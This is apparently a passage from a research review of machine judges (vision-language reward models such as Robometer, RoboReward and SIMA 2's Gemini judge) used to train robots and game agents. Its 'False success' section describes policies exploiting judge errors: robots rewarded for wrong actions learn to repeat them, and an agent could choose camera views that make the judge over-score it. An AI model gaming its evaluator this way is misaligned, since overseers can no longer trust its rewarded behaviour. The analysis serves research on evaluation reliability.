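With 20 attempts, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be luck, but most of the improvements over the starting policy are too large to be luck, so rewards from a specially trained judge can clearly improve a robot's policy. Where people also supplied rewards, theirs worked better, even though they were only 1 for success and 0 for failure. Robometer did not include this comparison, so its results do not show how close it comes to a human judge.

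*Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two reward models from the summer of 2026. One of them, *VLM-AR3L*, combines absolute and relative rewards.

### SIMA 2 and self-improvement in virtual worlds

The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used a machine judge to train a general agent in simulation. The team built the agent on Gemini Flash-Lite. It receives the same screen images as a human player and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. Its training worlds include commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and the Playhouse from DeepMind's 2022 study.

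SIMA 2 did most of its training without a machine judge. It first imitated recordings of human players, some with dialogue and reasoning added by Gemini. It then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success, for example by reading on-screen text. After these stages, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the training worlds and came close to human players, though it was still weaker at combat and gathering resources. These results provide little evidence about vision-language models as judges, because the rewards came from the checking programs.

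The judge is a Gemini-based reward model used in a separate self-improvement process. Gemini proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and the reward model scores the recorded trajectory. SIMA 2 then learns from this experience. The SIMA Team report that SIMA 2 acquired new skills this way in worlds where it had not trained before. They report that it also improved in photorealistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3, which have no game score or program to check success.

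The judge scores one attempt at a time, as RoboReward does, rather than comparing clips as in the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. The system solves the same problem, and it also chooses what the agent should learn, which Christiano and colleagues left to people. The task setter, the agent and the judge all derive from Gemini, so they may make the same mistakes. If all three were wrong about what an object in a game is for, nothing in the loop would reveal it.

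### What happens to the cost of labels

In RL-VLM-F, each robot-arm task had a budget of 20,000 labels from a vision-language model. A person would need about 27 hours to give that many at 750 an hour, the rate assumed for Atari in 2018. Because OpenAI limited the use of GPT-4V, the researchers could get only 500 labels from it for the cloth task and couldn't use it on the other tasks.

A general reward model needs no new labels for a new task. Training Robometer took four graphics processors about two days, after which it can score any robot video. The human work went into its training data. About 80% of the trajectories come from collections of expert demonstrations, most of which people recorded by controlling robots. They made these recordings for other purposes, so reusing them took almost no extra work, but a field without such an archive would have to create one.

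Using a model instead of a person to judge attempts currently saves little time on real robots. In the monkey and drawer experiments, training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so there were at least 86 attempts. Pressing a button 86 times to record success or failure takes a few minutes. In the Robometer experiments, a person still had to put the objects back after each attempt and could have pressed the button at the same time.

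In simulation, the environment resets itself and can produce millions of attempts with nobody present. A machine judge could also make the million or more comparisons that a rare event can require. But if only one in 200 randomly chosen pairs shows a real difference, a judge that wrongly reports a difference in 2% of the other pairs will produce about four false differences for every real one. Collecting more labels would average out random mistakes but not consistent ones.

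### False success

Labels collected during training can correct a reward model that fits the judge's answers badly, and a vision-language model can supply them often. RL-VLM-F collected 40 new labels every 4,000 steps in the robot-arm tasks. But if the judge misclassifies a closed drawer as open, more labels from it will only reinforce the error.

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt to open a drawer in which the robot missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When prompted to describe the video, the model produced a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled the box back. It seems to have filled in what usually happens after a gripper approaches a handle. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer, and its description of that video stopped just before the grasp.

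In a third video, the robot held the toy monkey above the towel without putting it down, and the model again gave 5 out of 5. Human annotators had made much the same mistake with OpenAI's simulated hand, and a model that judges from flat images has the same difficulty with depth.

During training in the bowl and corn experiments, Liang and colleagues observed that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had done something unrelated to the task, such as picking up the wrong object. The program then ended the attempt as a success, and the robot learned to repeat the mistake. In the corn task, a false success also made the robot move on to the lid before the corn was in the pot. After training with RoboReward, the robot did no better at this task than before.

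Accuracy also varies widely between set-ups. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.10 points on one collection of pick-and-place videos but by 1.39 on videos of two arms unfolding a towel. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.21 to 1.37. The collections differ in robot, task and scene as well as camera position, so these figures do not isolate the effect of viewpoint. Still, Liang and colleagues left out the wrist-camera videos from one dataset because the object was often out of the picture. A policy that can move its own camera, as in a first-person game, could learn to choose views that make the judge score it too highly.

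Lee and colleagues found that more accurate judges produced better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with the experiments by Tien and colleagues, in which reward models with over 90% accuracy produced failed policies. Lee and colleagues compared judges at different stages of training, including one with no training for the task, and differences that large should affect the policy. Among judges that are all fairly accurate, the remaining errors matter more, and a test on ordinary videos may not reveal them.

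The robot experiments also gave the policies little opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's errors. Training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 steps, compared with 50 million for an Atari agent, and the method could only steer a policy that already behaved roughly like its demonstrators. An agent trained in simulation for millions of steps against a frozen judge would have far more opportunity to exploit such errors.

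### Long tasks and unfamiliar solutions

Current judges miss most of what happens in a 30-minute recording. Robometer works from eight frames at a time, always including the first and the latest. If a robot spills something early in a 30-minute task and the spill is visible for two seconds, the model may lower its estimate at that moment. But when it scores the end of the task, the chance that one of its eight frames shows the spill is below 1%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't reliably keep track of key events in very long tasks. It also has no information about contact forces or how firmly the robot holds an object until the result is visible.

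RoboReward was designed for short tasks, and Lee and colleagues leave longer, multi-stage tasks to future work. The usual solution is to divide the task. In the corn experiment, a vision-language model split the instruction into two stages, and Robometer determined when the first was complete. Listing the steps in the instruction also helps, though a person or another model has to work them out in advance. On a recording of a robot making coffee, Robometer's estimate stalled or fell with a brief instruction but rose steadily with one that listed the steps.

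Robometer can take more account of what comes later in a task than the 2017 annotators, who had to ignore everything outside the clip. It learned to estimate progress from complete demonstrations, so it can reward opening the lid of a coffee machine before there is any coffee, much as a person who knows how the task usually goes would.

The same training ties the model to the way people do things. If a demonstrator takes a detour, the model learns to count the detour as progress. A robot that finds a quicker but unfamiliar method may get a low estimate until the result is visible, much as Go players underrated AlphaGo's move 37. The comparisons between failed and successful attempts should reduce this bias, since they concern results as well as methods. But none of these experiments tested a judge on behaviour better than anything in its training data, so they provide no evidence that a model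 trained on human demonstrations can recognise such behaviour when people cannot.

### What people still judge

Researchers now use human judgements mostly to check the judging model rather than to train the agent. The SIMA Team collected human ratings of success and side-by-side comparisons of two trajectories, and used them to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models. For tasks that no program could verify, five people rated each video independently, because raters did not always agree. In the RoboReward benchmark, only one person checked each example.

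Checking a judge takes far fewer human labels than training. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, 400 randomly chosen human comparisons are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. At the 2018 rate, people would make that many in about half an hour. But the estimate applies only to the kind of behaviour in the sample. As the agent changes, people have to check new clips, especially those the judge scores highly, because a policy that exploits the judge will produce more high-scoring clips.

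Human feedback can also correct a machine judge directly, as *Preference VLM* recommends. Both robot datasets used RoboArena's human scores this way, adding real failures to the artificial ones. The real failures could not replace the artificial ones because RoboArena covers only one type of robot. A model trained on RoboArena's failures without the artificial ones did just as well on new RoboArena videos but much worse on the other robots.
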